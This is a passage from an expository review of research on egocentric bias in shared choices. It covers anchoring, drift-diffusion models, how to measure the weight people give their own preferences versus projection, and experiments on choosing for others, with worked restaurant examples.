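Paying people for accuracy is another way to test whether they adjust, since a reward should make them adjust further. For decades, rewards for accuracy mostly failed to reduce the influence of numbers supplied by an experimenter. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argue that people adjust from these numbers too, but that uncertainty about which direction to adjust hides it.

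Simmons and his co-authors give the example of guessing the average number of hairs on a buffalo. Someone who first considers 500,000 might guess 520,000. If she then learns that she will be paid for accuracy, she may wonder whether she should have gone down instead, and move back towards 500,000. Someone who starts from 10 hairs knows that the answer is higher, so a reward will make her move further up. When people are unsure of the direction, some revise away from the anchor and others towards it, so the average distance from the anchor may not change even though everyone has thought harder. In their experiments, rewards did increase the distance when people were certain of the direction, whether the anchor was the experimenter's or their own.

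In the cola experiment, it was obvious which way to adjust. People who knew what was in the cups had an advantage over those who didn't, so their estimates had to come down. With tastes, the right direction is often unclear. If Anna rates Thai food 9, Ben has little room to like it more. If she rates it 5, he could easily like it more or less than she does, and she may adjust the wrong way, as many husbands and wives did when predicting their partner's preferences. Paying Anna for accuracy might therefore improve her guesses about Ben's ratings more for her favourites than for restaurants she thinks are just all right.

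Uncertainty about direction can't explain the river experiment's evidence against the step-by-step account, because the hints told people which way to go. And if Simmons and his co-authors are right that supplied and self-generated anchors work in much the same way, it is harder to dismiss Röseler and colleagues' results on the grounds that they used supplied numbers. However, the river experiment varied time and offered no reward, so it did not repeat the conditions in which Simmons and his co-authors found adjustment.

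### Slow choices without an adjustment stage

Response times have another possible explanation. Harris, Clithero and Hutcherson (2018), in *Accounting for Taste*, studied food choices with an evidence-accumulation model, which treats a choice as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. When someone sees a food, evidence for and against it accumulates moment by moment. She says yes if the total reaches an upper threshold and no if it reaches a lower one. The average speed and direction of the build-up is called the drift. For a food that she rates for taste and health, the drift is

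v = w_taste × taste + w_health × health,

where the two weights show how much each quality matters to the person who will eat the food.

An earlier poster, *A Multi-Attribute Neurocomputational Model Explains Divergent Choices for Self and Others* (2016), describes the experiment's design. After fasting for three hours, 38 people with no dietary restrictions made 200 food choices for themselves, 200 for someone who, like them, cared mainly about taste, and 200 for someone who ate healthily. They had seen videos of both partners, and one randomly chosen decision for each recipient took effect. In the fitted model, taste had about four times as much weight as health when people chose for themselves, while health had six times as much weight as taste when they chose for the healthy eater.

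Participants took longer when they chose differently for someone else than for themselves. The delay could come from adjustment, but *Applying the DDM* (Hutcherson, 2019) explains how it can also occur without any. People decide slowly and inconsistently about foods they have no strong feelings about, so those foods will be overrepresented among the choices that differ, making those choices slower even if people choose for others exactly as they choose for themselves.

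The size of this effect can be worked out for a simple case. With thresholds at a distance z above and below the starting point and noise of size s, the standard formulas are

chance of saying no = 1 / (1 + e^(2vz/s²))

average decision time = (z/v) × tanh(vz/s²),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Let z and s both be 0.1. A food that Anna clearly likes, with a drift of 0.2, takes her 0.48 seconds, and she refuses it 2 per cent of the time. A food she barely prefers to nothing, with a drift of 0.01, takes her a full second, and she refuses it 45 per cent of the time. Now let her decide about each food twice, both times for herself. Her two answers will differ about 4 per cent of the time for the first food and about half the time for the second. Averaged over the two foods, her decisions take 0.96 seconds when the answers differ and 0.66 when they match. Nothing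 in this example involves another person, and Anna has not adjusted from anything.

Slow choices could still come from adjustment, so Harris and her co-authors tested this explanation in an appendix for the paper's reviewers. They built three models in which people begin with their own weights and then shift to the other person's, either suddenly after a delay, gradually from the start, or gradually after a delay. They compared these with a model that used one set of weights throughout, using two scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. By the stricter score, the single set of weights was best for 36 of the 38 people when they chose for the similar partner and for 32 when they chose for the healthy eater. By the more lenient score, the numbers were 28 and 24, and the sudden-shift model did marginally better overall for the similar partner. A minority of people may have started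 from their own tastes, but most of the data can be explained without assuming this.

Brain recordings supported the same conclusion. Signals related to a food's value emerged in the same period, roughly half a second after the food appeared, whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else. If people first worked out what they would like themselves, we might expect their own preferences to show up earlier. People took longer to choose for others, which Harris and her co-authors attribute to greater caution, meaning that people waited for more evidence before deciding.

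In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015) fitted an evidence accumulation model to food choices and found that it also accurately predicted decisions in which people weighed their own benefits against others'.

The model with a single set of weights does not easily explain all of Epley's results. In that model, people under time pressure settle for less evidence, so their answers should become more erratic and move towards an even split. The answers of Epley's hurried students moved away from an even split, from 50 and 45 per cent to 66 and 28. To account for this, the model would need an addition, such as a starting point closer to the person's own answer. That starting point would be a kind of anchor, but people would not adjust away from it in steps. Harris and her co-authors did not compare hurried with unhurried choices,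 so their experiment cannot settle whether an anchor is needed.

### When stopping early is sensible

Even if people adjust in steps and stop too soon, they may have good reason to. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, treat adjustment as a trade-off between the error in a judgement and the time and effort of thinking further. They call their approach resource-rational because it is based on what a sensible person would do with limited time and mental capacity.

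Suppose Anna would conclude that Ben rates Thai food 3 if she thought about it for long enough, and each step of thought halves her remaining distance from that answer. Starting from her own rating of 9, her first step reduces her error by 3 points, her second by 1.5 and her third by 0.75. If a step is worth the effort only when it reduces her error by at least one point, she should stop after two and guess 4.5, which leaves a quarter of the original gap. If half a point is enough, she should take the third step and guess 3.75, which leaves an eighth. In both cases she is right to stop, even though her guess is still too close to her own rating.

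Lieder and his co-authors show that a model based on this trade-off can account for ten findings about anchoring, including Simmons's on rewards and direction. They cite evidence that time pressure, alcohol and having to think about something else all reduce adjustment. But Röseler and his co-authors cite failed attempts to replicate some of this work, and note that people in Lieder's own experiments relied more on anchors when time was costly, although the task was quite unlike the usual ones. If time has no effect on how far people adjust, the trade-off cannot explain why they stop.

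When Anna guesses what Ben wants, she does all the thinking, but much of the harm from a mistake falls on Ben and Cara. She may therefore stop thinking at a point that is sensible for her but too early for the group.

### What survives if people do not adjust in steps

Most claims about egocentric group decisions do not depend on how a person arrives at a guess. If a third of Anna's own rating leaks into her estimates of Ben's and Cara's, and she gives all three people equal weight, her own taste has an effective weight of

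1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 0.56. In the dinner example, Thai wins whenever this figure is above 0.5. The calculation is the same whether she worked down from 9 or blended two ratings at once, and showing her the real ratings would correct her guesses in both cases. Nor does the argument depend on steps when Anna gives other people's known preferences too little weight, or when she is slow to change her mind after hearing them, which is what the weight of advice measures.

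However, if people do stop at the first plausible value, a fixed weight is only an approximation. Suppose again that Anna thinks Ben's rating could be anywhere from 2 to 5. We can compare her guesses with a blend that always gives one third of the weight to her own rating and two thirds to Ben's true rating of 3.

| Anna's own rating | Guess if she adjusts in steps of one | Guess if she blends |
|---|---|---|
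| 10 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

The two methods give very similar guesses when Anna likes Thai food much more than Ben does, which is when a wrong guess is most likely to change the group's choice. They differ when her own rating is already plausible for him, because then she has no reason to adjust it. Researchers who fit one projection figure to all of a person's guesses may therefore describe those guesses well on average but miss this pattern.

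The claims about speed are the least certain. If people start from their own view and adjust, someone who has one minute to choose a restaurant for a group should pick one closer to her own favourite, and giving her more time should help the others. If other people's tastes enter the decision from the beginning, as Harris's results suggest, rushing her should mainly make her choice less consistent. Epley's experiments with Tom's messages support the first prediction, but none of the studies described here put people under time pressure while they chose something for a group.

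## How can the weight on one's own preferences be measured?

An observer who knows everybody's ratings but sees only Anna's choices can infer her effective own-weight, which mixes her true own-weight w with her projection a.

Her score for a restaurant combines her own rating with her estimate of the others' average, and that estimate is itself partly her own rating:

w × own + (1 − w) × [a × own + (1 − a) × others].

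Collecting the terms gives

[w + (1 − w)a] × own + (1 − w)(1 − a) × others.

The effective own-weight is the part in square brackets, w + (1 − w)a. Anna gives herself w knowingly and a further (1 − w)a without realising it, because her estimate of Ben's and Cara's tastes is partly based on her own.

Three very different people could all have an effective own-weight of 0.6.

| Chooser | w | a | Guess at others' average (Thai, Italian) | Score for Thai | Score for Italian |
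|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed but self-centred | 0.6 | 0 | 3.5, 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Fair but mistaken | 1/3 | 0.4 | 5.7, 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Selfless but badly mistaken | 0 | 0.6 | 6.8, 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The selfless chooser tries to please only Ben and Cara, and still takes them to the Thai restaurant. An observer couldn't tell these choosers apart even by watching them choose repeatedly, because any possible restaurant would get the same score from each of them.

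An observer who also knows a can recover the true weight from the effective weight e:

w = (e − a) / (1 − a).

If e is 0.6, a projection of 0.3 implies that Anna's own-weight is 0.43, which is egocentric in a group of three. A projection of 0.4 implies an own-weight of exactly one third, and a projection of 0.5 implies 0.2, which is less than her share. A fairly small error in measuring projection can therefore change whether Anna appears to give herself too much weight or too little. Without a measure of projection, the effective own-weight only sets an upper limit on w.

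### Noisy choices and vague knowledge

In practice, researchers see which restaurant Anna picks but not the scores behind her choice. A single choice of Thai shows only that her effective own-weight is above 0.5. To estimate it more closely, they need many choices between options that divide the group, because when everyone ranks the options alike, her choice does not depend on the weights. They can then fit a logistic regression, in which the chance of choosing Thai rises smoothly with its lead over Italian. The regression gives one coefficient for Anna's own ratings and one for the others' average. Both shrink if she chooses carelessly, but their ratio stays the same. Coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 imply an effective own-weight of 0.6, and so do 0.6 and 0.4.

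Errors from careless responses do not always cancel out. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, a treatment that made people less sensitive to the amounts on offer also made them look slightly more generous. They took the payment for themselves in 42.9 per cent of choices, compared with 45.2 per cent in the baseline group.

*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants could intervene in another person's choice between two options and decide which one that person would get. In a regression, the intervener's own preference and the recipient's preference both predicted which option she picked, and the two coefficients did not differ significantly. Read as weights, they would put the weight on her own preference near one half, although a difference that is not significant may still be real. The fair benchmark is zero, because only the recipient received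 the option, so an intervener who simply wanted to please him would have given her own taste no weight. She may have assumed that he shared her taste, or she may have thought her own favourite the more respectable choice. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

Poor information can also raise the effective own-weight without any projection. If Anna has only a vague idea of what Ben and Cara like, she may keep her guesses near the middle of the scale. Say she guesses that they would rate Italian one point higher than Thai, when the true difference is three points. With equal weights, Thai gains 1/3 × 3 = 1 point from her own ratings and loses 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 points from theirs, so she chooses Thai. Over many such choices, she would look like a well-informed person with an own-weight of 0.6, even though she weighted everyone equally and her cautious guesses may have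 been the best she could make.

*The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior* (Chakraborty and Henkel, 2025) examines interpersonal uncertainty, which means not knowing how one's choices will affect other people's utility (how well off they feel). The study compared ordinary decisions about dividing things between people with decisions that kept the uncertainty but had no consequences for anybody else. People behaved very similarly in both, including by favouring themselves. Some behaviour that looks like indifference to others may therefore come from not knowing what things are worth to them.

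### Showing people what the others want

If Anna sees the others' ratings and believes them, projection and vagueness both disappear, and her effective own-weight equals her true one. Ballyk's choosers did not need to guess either, because they could choose whichever option the recipient preferred.

Researchers can also measure projection by comparing informed and uninformed choosers. Suppose they randomly divide people into two groups and show the ratings to only one. If the effective own-weight is 0.6 in the uninformed group and 1/3 in the informed group, the difference of 0.27 estimates (1 − w)a. Dividing it by 1 − w, which is 2/3, gives a projection of 0.4. This calculation treats the whole difference as projection, although some of it could come from vague knowledge. To separate the two, researchers would also have to ask the uninformed group to guess the ratings.

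Showing people the ratings may also change the weight being measured. A person looking at a table with three names and three numbers in each column will almost certainly think of averaging them. Someone who would normally just follow her own taste might then choose more fairly than she does at dinner, where she has no such table. The informed group's own-weight is therefore a good measure of how people treat preferences they know about, but a less certain guide to how they treat the same preferences when nobody has drawn attention to them.

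### Asking for predictions separately

Researchers can record people's guesses about others' ratings and use them in place of the true ratings, instead of correcting the guesses. The fair but mistaken chooser guesses that the others' averages are 5.7 for Thai and 6.3 for Italian. Her Thai score of 6.8 is one third of the way from 5.7 to her own rating of 9, so her own-weight is one third. Her Italian score is also one third of the way from her guess to her own rating. Researchers can make this calculation without knowing what Ben and Cara really like.

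The method works badly for the people who project most. If Anna assumes that everyone is almost like her, her guesses are almost the same as her own ratings, so any weight between the two produces nearly the same choice. The timing of the questions matters too. If she makes her guesses before choosing, they may remind her to think of the others. If she makes them afterwards, she may adjust them to justify her choice.

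*Family members' projections of each other's preference and influence* (Dellaert, Prodigalidad and Louviere, 1998) applied the idea to families planning holidays. It used conjoint analysis, in which people evaluate whole options that vary in several features, and the researcher works out how much each feature matters to them. To predict what her family will want as a whole, a mother needs to know what each member likes and how much each member's wishes will count, and she can be wrong about either.

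In the dinner example, the table's joint rating of Thai is 5.33 if everyone has equal influence. Anna predicts 7.17 with the projection of 0.5 from the opening example. If she knows the others' ratings but wrongly believes that her own opinion will carry 60 per cent of the weight, she predicts 6.8. Both errors lead her to overestimate the joint rating, so comparing it with her prediction alone would not show which error she made.

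Dellaert and his co-authors therefore first compared each family member's predictions of the others' preferences with the preferences the others reported. They then compared predictions of each member's influence with the influence observed in the family's joint evaluations. Family members were rather poor at predicting preferences but fairly accurate about influence. *Residential choices and interaction in three-member households* (Marcucci, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2011) cites the study as showing that people are also poor judges of influence, the opposite of what the study's abstract reports.

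This result suggests that families misjudge joint preferences mainly because they misjudge tastes, but it doesn't show how much weight any member thinks her own taste deserves. A mother may know that the teenagers usually get their way over holidays and still believe that her own wishes should count for more. Influence describes what happens in a joint decision, while own-weight describes how one person scores the options. Researchers often measure influence by comparing each member's initial preference with the group's choice, as Marcucci and colleagues did with mothers, fathers and adolescents choosing a home. By this measure, if Anna's table eats Italian food, Cara looks as influential as Ben even if she said nothing.

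Beck, Rose and Hensher (2010), in *The accuracy of proxy responses in a stated choice setting*, asked pairs of people from the same household to predict each other's choices of car. Students at the University of Sydney recruited the pairs. Each person saw four sets of three cars, which differed in price, engine size, fuel efficiency, brakes, air conditioning and transmission. Working separately, they chose one car or none from each set and predicted what the other person would choose.

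People predicted the same choice as their own in 59 per cent of the sets, but the two people's actual choices matched in only 52 per cent. If people copied their own choice some of the time and otherwise expected agreement as often as it really occurred, a rough calculation suggests they copied about 15 per cent of the time, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.52 is about 0.59. In a pair who weigh each other equally, a projection of 0.15 raises the effective own-weight from 0.5 to about 0.57. By this measure, people who shared a household projected only modestly, though they still predicted the other person's choice wrongly at least a third of the time.

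However, when Beck and colleagues estimated how much people were willing to pay for each feature, the average predicted amounts did not differ significantly from the real ones. Averages can hide projection because the errors cancel. With a projection of 0.5, Anna guesses that Ben rates Thai 6, and Ben guesses that Anna rates it 6. Their average guess equals the average of their true ratings, 3 and 9, but each of them is wrong by three points. Researchers therefore have to compare each prediction with the actual preferences of the person it was about.

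Beck and colleagues describe a more complete design by Arora (2006), who collected four sets of choices: people's own, their predictions for the other members, their predictions for the group, and the group's actual choices. Participants predicted one another poorly, and what they expected the group to want differed from what it did want. Economists have taken the same approach to retirement. Michaud, van Soest and Bissonnette (2018), in *Understanding Joint Retirement*, model couples who decide when to retire without fully knowing each other's preferences, and they jointly estimate those preferences and the bargaining between the spouses. For decisions about money, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same people both made choices and predicted somebody else's. Their choices showed how much they cared about another person's payoff, and their predictions showed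 how much they thought other people cared.

### Making concern for others costly

Some people may not care about the other person at all, and many experiments have trouble detecting them. A researcher might ask a participant whether a stranger should get $9 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $18.50. A participant who doesn't care what the stranger gets loses nothing by giving either answer, so she picks one, and the researcher records a preference she doesn't have.

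In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) compare questions with "no skin in the game" to questions in which benefiting a stranger costs the participant money. They recruited 300 American adults online and excluded 33 who seemed inattentive. Each participant completed 20 lists of choices between two options. The options changed step by step from row to row, and the participant marked the row where she switched from one to the other. Her indifference point, where she finds the two options equally good, is roughly where she switched. One participant in five received a bonus based on her choice in one randomly selected row.

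One list involves only the participant's own money. In each row, the participant chooses between a sure payment of 18 − x dollars and a 50 per cent chance of 14 + 0.5x dollars. x rises from row to row, so the sure payment shrinks as the prize grows. x\* is the value at which the participant finds the two equally attractive. If x\* is 9, the participant finds $9 for certain as attractive as a 50 per cent chance of $18.50.

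The researchers then double both amounts and offer them to another online worker. In one list, the participant chooses between the other person getting $18 for certain and various sums for herself. The sum she finds equally good is y\*. In another list, the other person would instead get a 50 per cent chance of $37, and the sum she finds equally good is z\*. Both y\* and z\* measure, in her own dollars, how much she values what the other person would get.

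Suppose her y\* is 6 and her z\* is 4. She values the certain payment more than the gamble when the other person receives them, although she found the corresponding options equally good for herself. She is therefore more cautious for the other person than for herself. If y\* were below z\*, she would be more cautious for herself. This comparison assumes that doubling two equally good options leaves them equally good. Someone who cares nothing for the other person would always take the money, even a single dollar, so her y\* and z\* would be close to zero.

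Agranov and colleagues classified people as selfish if, in at least two of six questions, they preferred any possible payment to themselves over a payment to the other person. Of the 267 participants, 54 (20 per cent) were selfish in the questions about risk and 31 (12 per cent) in parallel questions about waiting for money. Only 28 were selfish in both, so much of the selfishness depended on the kind of question. The 20 per cent for risk is close to the 25 per cent that Agranov and colleagues cite from an earlier experiment by Fisman and others (2007).

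The costly and costless questions led to opposite conclusions about the remaining participants. The table shows the results for gambles with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

| How cautious people were | Costly questions | Costless questions |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious for the other person | 45% | 25% |
| Equally cautious for both | 31% | 12% |
| More cautious for themselves | 24% | 63% |

The selfish participants cannot explain the difference, because both columns leave them out. Including them hardly changed the costless results. The difference may help explain why earlier research is inconsistent. Agranov and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that used costless questions. One found people less cautious with other people's money, and the other found them more cautious.

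The researchers trust the costly questions more, partly because they gave more consistent results across tasks. They also fitted a model to each set of questions and used it to predict answers to a question they had held back. The model based on costly questions predicted these answers better, but the test was a little uneven because the held-back question was also a costly one, in which participants chose between money for themselves and a gamble for the other person.

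The fitted model also has no separate term for how much a participant cares about the other person, which is a weakness for measuring own-weight. It values x dollars as x to the power 0.62 when the money is one's own and x to the power 0.55 when it is the other person's, and a lower power means more caution. With these powers, a 50 per cent chance of $37 is worth about $12.10 for certain to oneself and about $10.50 for the other person. If a participant thinks $18 for the other person is only as good as $9 for herself, the model can represent this only by lowering the power for the other person's money, in this case to about 0.47, whatever she thinks about risk. Part of what looks like extra caution may therefore be a lower weight on the other person.

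The comparison between y\* and z\* avoids this problem, because any such weight lowers both amounts. That is one reason to prefer the simpler analysis, in which 45 per cent of people were more cautious for the other person, compared with 81 per cent in the individual estimates from the fitted model. Even the simpler analysis may overstate how many people treat both alike, because the lists moved in steps of one dollar, so someone who cares only a little about the other person might put both y\* and z\* at $1.

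Psychologists often express concern for others as a welfare trade-off ratio. *When Giving More Makes You Look Worse* uses this term for how much one person cares about another's welfare. A participant who values $18 for a stranger as much as $9 for herself has a ratio of one half. Like a dictator game, the ratio measures concern for another person's payoff, not for their preferences.

When Anna chooses Italian for the shared dinner, she gives up three points of her own rating. If she had liked both restaurants equally, she would have given up nothing, and her choice would not have shown how much she cares for Ben and Cara. Researchers estimating own-weight therefore learn most from choices in which pleasing the others requires a sacrifice. Projection can still affect these choices, however. Agranov's participants were choosing for a stranger, so someone who chose the safe payment may have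 been guessing at what the stranger wanted.

### Are two people's ratings comparable?

All of these calculations, like the equal-weight benchmark, assume that Anna's and Ben's points are worth the same. Choices can't confirm this, because if Ben halved all his ratings, he would still rank the restaurants in the same order and accept the same gambles between them.

Rescaling a person's ratings changes the weight on them, though. Anna might give her own ratings a weight of 0.5 and Ben's and Cara's 0.25 each, so she counts herself twice as much as Ben. If Ben halves all his ratings, the weight on them must double to 0.5 to produce the same choices. Anna then appears to count herself and Ben equally, although neither has changed their mind. A similar change of units could make a generous person look selfish.

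Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, points out that it is meaningless to say that someone puts more weight on one person's utility than on another's, because a different choice of units could reverse the statement. Comparing the ratios that different people use is still meaningful. For example, Cara might weight Anna's and Ben's ratings equally, a ratio of 1, while Anna gives her own ratings twice the weight of Ben's, a ratio of 2. If Ben halves his ratings, the weights on them must double to represent the same preferences. Anna's ratio then falls to 1 and Cara's to one half, but Anna's is still twice Cara's.

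An outsider's judgement can therefore serve as a standard. Cara's ratio would be a reasonable one if she had no stake in the dinner and knew how much Anna and Ben each cared about it. Anna and Ben can also be compared directly. If each gives their own preferences twice the weight of the other's, the ratio of Anna's weight to Ben's is 2 for Anna and one half for Ben. Her ratio is four times his, whatever units they use. If both were impartial and agreed about how much each cared, the two ratios would be the same. The comparison shows that somebody is favouring themselves, but not whether it is Anna, Ben or both. Projection would also increase the gap, so both have to know each other's ratings.

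Mori also uses a measure that needs no ratings. He defines a person's rate of substitution between two improvements as how much she values one relative to the other, which gambles can reveal. If Anna is indifferent between Ben getting his preferred meal for certain and a 50 per cent chance of getting her own preferred meal, she values her own improvement twice as much as his. She may have this preference because she cares more about herself than about Ben, or because she believes that she cares more about food than he does. Mori also assumes that anyone who cares about Ben agrees with Ben about what is good for him, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

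To compare people's utilities directly, researchers have to choose a common unit, and each choice has a drawback. When Jern and Kemp modelled Alice and Bob's candy, they assumed that both people's utilities came from the same statistical distribution, in effect assuming that the two care about candy equally. Beck and colleagues measured preferences in money, as the ratio between the effect of a feature and the effect of the price. This is convenient, but a dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Mori describes a third approach, called relative utilitarianism, which rescales everybody's utility to run from 0 to 1. It treats someone who mildly prefers Italian food as if he cared as much as someone who can't stand anything else.

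The result also depends on how researchers average weights across people. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, a third of the choosers seemed to want to harm the other person, and 11 per cent seemed to want to reduce their own payoff. The 30 who remained after both groups were excluded weighed their own payoff, on average, nine times as heavily as the other person's. But the average share of weight they gave to their own payoff was 0.755, which corresponds to a ratio of only about three to one.

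Both figures come from the same 30 people. If one person weighs both payoffs equally (a ratio of 1 and a share of 0.5) and another has a ratio of 19 (a share of 0.95), their average ratio is 10, but their average share is 0.725, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.6. A few people who give others almost no weight can make the average ratio very large, so the figure of nine probably exaggerates how selfish a typical participant was.

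Multiplying the ratios together and taking the appropriate root gives their geometric mean, a compromise of about 4.4 for these two people. In Mori's theory, when there are at least three people, the geometric mean of everyone's ratios is the only rule that treats everyone's views alike, adopts any preferences that everybody shares, and weighs two people against each other regardless of how anyone feels about a third.

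Claims about egocentrism therefore differ in how much they assume. The claim that Anna's own-weight is above one third assumes that her points and Ben's are worth the same. The claim that her own-weight fell after she saw the others' ratings assumes only that everyone kept using the scale as they had before. For this reason, conclusions from experiments that compare groups of people under different conditions are better supported.

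### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Effective own-weight, estimated from choices | Own-weight and projection combined | Vague knowledge of the others' tastes also raises it |
| Own-weight when people can see the others' ratings | Treatment of known preferences | Seeing the ratings may prompt people to be fair |
| Own-weight estimated from choices and stated guesses | Own-weight, even if the guesses are wrong | People may adjust their guesses to fit their choice |
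| Projection, from guesses and true ratings | Leakage of one's own taste into guesses | People may really have similar tastes |
| Costless choices for someone else | Preferences on that person's behalf | Selfish people can give any answer |
| Costly choices for someone else | Concern for that person, in the chooser's own money | Guesses about what the person wants |
| Conditional choice list | Willingness to follow a recipient's preference | Choosers may think their own option is better for both |
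| Weight of advice | Movement from a first opinion towards someone else's | People may have good reason to trust their own opinion |
| Influence weight | A member's effect on the group's choice | Members who already agreed with the others look influential |

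## When one person chooses for everyone, whose preferences count?

People often leave a shared choice to one member of the group. In a pilot study reported in *How Consumers Make Unilateral Decisions in Joint Consumption* (Wang, 2022), participants said that one person had made about half of their shared-consumption decisions alone. That person may favour their own tastes or give way too readily, and it is hard to tell which without a standard of comparison. One standard is the equal-weight benchmark, and another is what people choose for a group they don't belong to, when their own preferences aren't at stake.

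### What outsiders choose

In *Group modeling* (2004), Masthoff studied how a television should choose clips for several viewers at once. She gave 39 computing students three people's ratings of ten video clips and asked which clips the three should watch together if they had time for one, for two, and so on up to seven. She did not ask the students to play the viewers themselves because she thought that anyone playing a viewer might defend that viewer's interests.

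| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

Almost all the students put F first. F and E have the same total, but the lowest rating is 8 for F and 7 for E. Nobody put A first, although John and Mary both prefer it to F, so it would have beaten F in a majority vote. Seven students used the highest average for all seven choices. Five protected the worst-off viewer throughout, and six more did so until their last choice. Another five used the average after ruling out any clip that somebody strongly disliked. Eight students picked G ahead of D, although D is at least as good for everybody, and two of them said they had looked for small gaps between the ratings. Masthoff found no dominant rule, but many of the students tried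 to avoid clips that any viewer hated.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, could tell such rules apart more easily because their participants made choices for 20 different sets of ratings. Each participant acted as a hotel manager choosing one drink to serve to two guests. In one set, each drink was the best choice under a different rule.

| Drink | Less satisfied guest | More satisfied guest | Total | Rule that selects it |
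|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | Make the guests as equal as possible |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | Protect the worst-off guest |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | Get the highest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | Make one guest as happy as possible |

The researchers used all 20 choices to infer which rule best described each participant. Of the 36 people who saw the standard version, 83 per cent best fitted the rule of protecting the worst-off guest, and only 3 per cent the rule of choosing the highest total. The worst-off rule was also the most common, fitting 63 to 83 per cent of participants, in three versions in which a robot served the drink.

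In a second experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Most protected the guest who would come out worst over the whole series, even if that made a single round less balanced. Someone who ignores Ben's wishes tonight may therefore be making up for a dinner that Cara disliked last week.

In a fifth version of the first experiment, the researchers told 33 people that they were one of the two guests, but not which one. Only 48 per cent made choices that fitted the worst-off rule, while 18 per cent fitted the highest total and 27 per cent the highest single rating. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody's choices, the worst-off guest had a weight of 0.52 and the total had 0.48, whereas in the other four versions the worst-off guest had all the weight. People also gave different reasons. Those choosing for strangers tended to use words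 such as "fair" and "balanced", whereas one of the guests wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy".

This shift towards the highest total was not egocentric, since the players did not know which ratings were their own. It was also modest, and the differences among the five versions were not statistically significant overall. Nobody received a drink or any money that depended on the choice, and Gates and her co-authors think people with a real stake might have been more cautious. But Masthoff found something similar when 22 university staff imagined themselves as one of the three viewers and judged finished sequences of clips. They cared more than she expected about each person seeing their own favourite, even when somebody else would hate it.

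At Anna's table, an outsider would almost certainly choose Italian, because it wins under both the average and the worst-off rule. But the worst-off rule makes an own-weight harder to interpret. Suppose Anna rates an Indian restaurant 4 and the others rate it 8, while she rates a Greek one 5 and they rate it 6. Someone protecting the worst-off member would choose the Greek restaurant, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 4. If Anna did so, an observer who assumed she was averaging would infer an own-weight above two thirds. But she might have made the same choice if Ben had been the one who disliked Indian food, and in that case she is not egocentric.

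### Choosers who share the outcome

In Ballyk's experiment, University of Toronto students compared 41 sure sums with a 50 per cent chance of $10. They chose for themselves alone and also for a pair, where the choice applied to both them and an anonymous recipient. For each sum, when choosing for the pair, they could insist on one option or match the recipient's preference. They knew exactly what they wanted for themselves.

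Of the 96 students in the main version, 41 (43 per cent) went along with the recipient for at least one sum, and 35 (37 per cent) did so for at least two. Another 37 made the same choices for the pair as they had for themselves. About 10 per cent took less risk for the pair than for themselves whatever the recipient wanted, and about 9 per cent took more. Only one student deliberately chose what the recipient did not want.

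The students who gave way did so only within a limited range of sure sums, with a median width of 10 rows of the list, or $2.50. For example, if Anna thinks $4 for certain is as good as the gamble, she might insist on the gamble when the sure sum is below $3, insist on the sure sum when it is above $5.50, and let the recipient decide in between. A recipient who values the gamble at $5 would then always get what he wants, but one who values it at $7 would have to accept sure sums between $5.50 and $7 when he would rather gamble.

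These ranges followed the students' own attitudes to risk. Nine in ten included the student's own valuation of the gamble, and about half extended on both sides of it. But most students stopped near $5, the gamble's average payout, which separates people who avoid risk from people who seek it. Among the accommodating students, 8 of the 13 who disliked risk went along only with recipients who disliked it too or were neutral, and 11 of the 15 who liked risk went along only with recipients who liked it or were neutral. So a cautious student would usually accommodate someone even more cautious, but not someone who liked risk.

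These limits need not reflect egocentrism, because an impartial chooser would also have limits. When the sure sum is close to Anna's own valuation of the gamble, she hardly cares which option she gets, so she should let the recipient decide. When it is $9, she would lose a lot by taking the gamble, while a recipient who still prefers the gamble must value it at between $9 and $10, and would lose at most $1 by taking the money.

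A rough calculation shows how wide the range should be. Let m be Anna's valuation of the gamble, x the sure sum, and w her own-weight. Assume that other people's valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and that the strength of a preference is the difference in dollars between the two options. For a sum above m, Anna loses x − m by giving way. A recipient who wants the gamble anyway loses (10 − x)/2 on average if she insists. She should give way as long as

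w(x − m) < (1 − w)(10 − x)/2.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for sums below m. The distance between the two limits, in dollars, is

10 × (1 − w)/(1 + w),

whatever Anna's own valuation is. With equal weights, which in a pair means a w of 0.5, she should give way over a range of $3.33. The median range of $2.50 implies an own-weight of 0.6, so a typical accommodating student was only slightly egocentric. A student who never gave way, even for one 25-cent step, behaved as if her own-weight were above 0.95. These figures are probably too high, because people's valuations tend to cluster near the middle, which makes a disagreeing recipient's preference weaker and an impartial range narrower. That correction could make the accommodating students look impartial, but the 57 per cent who never gave way would still look strongly egocentric, unless they thought that their own choice was better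 for both people.

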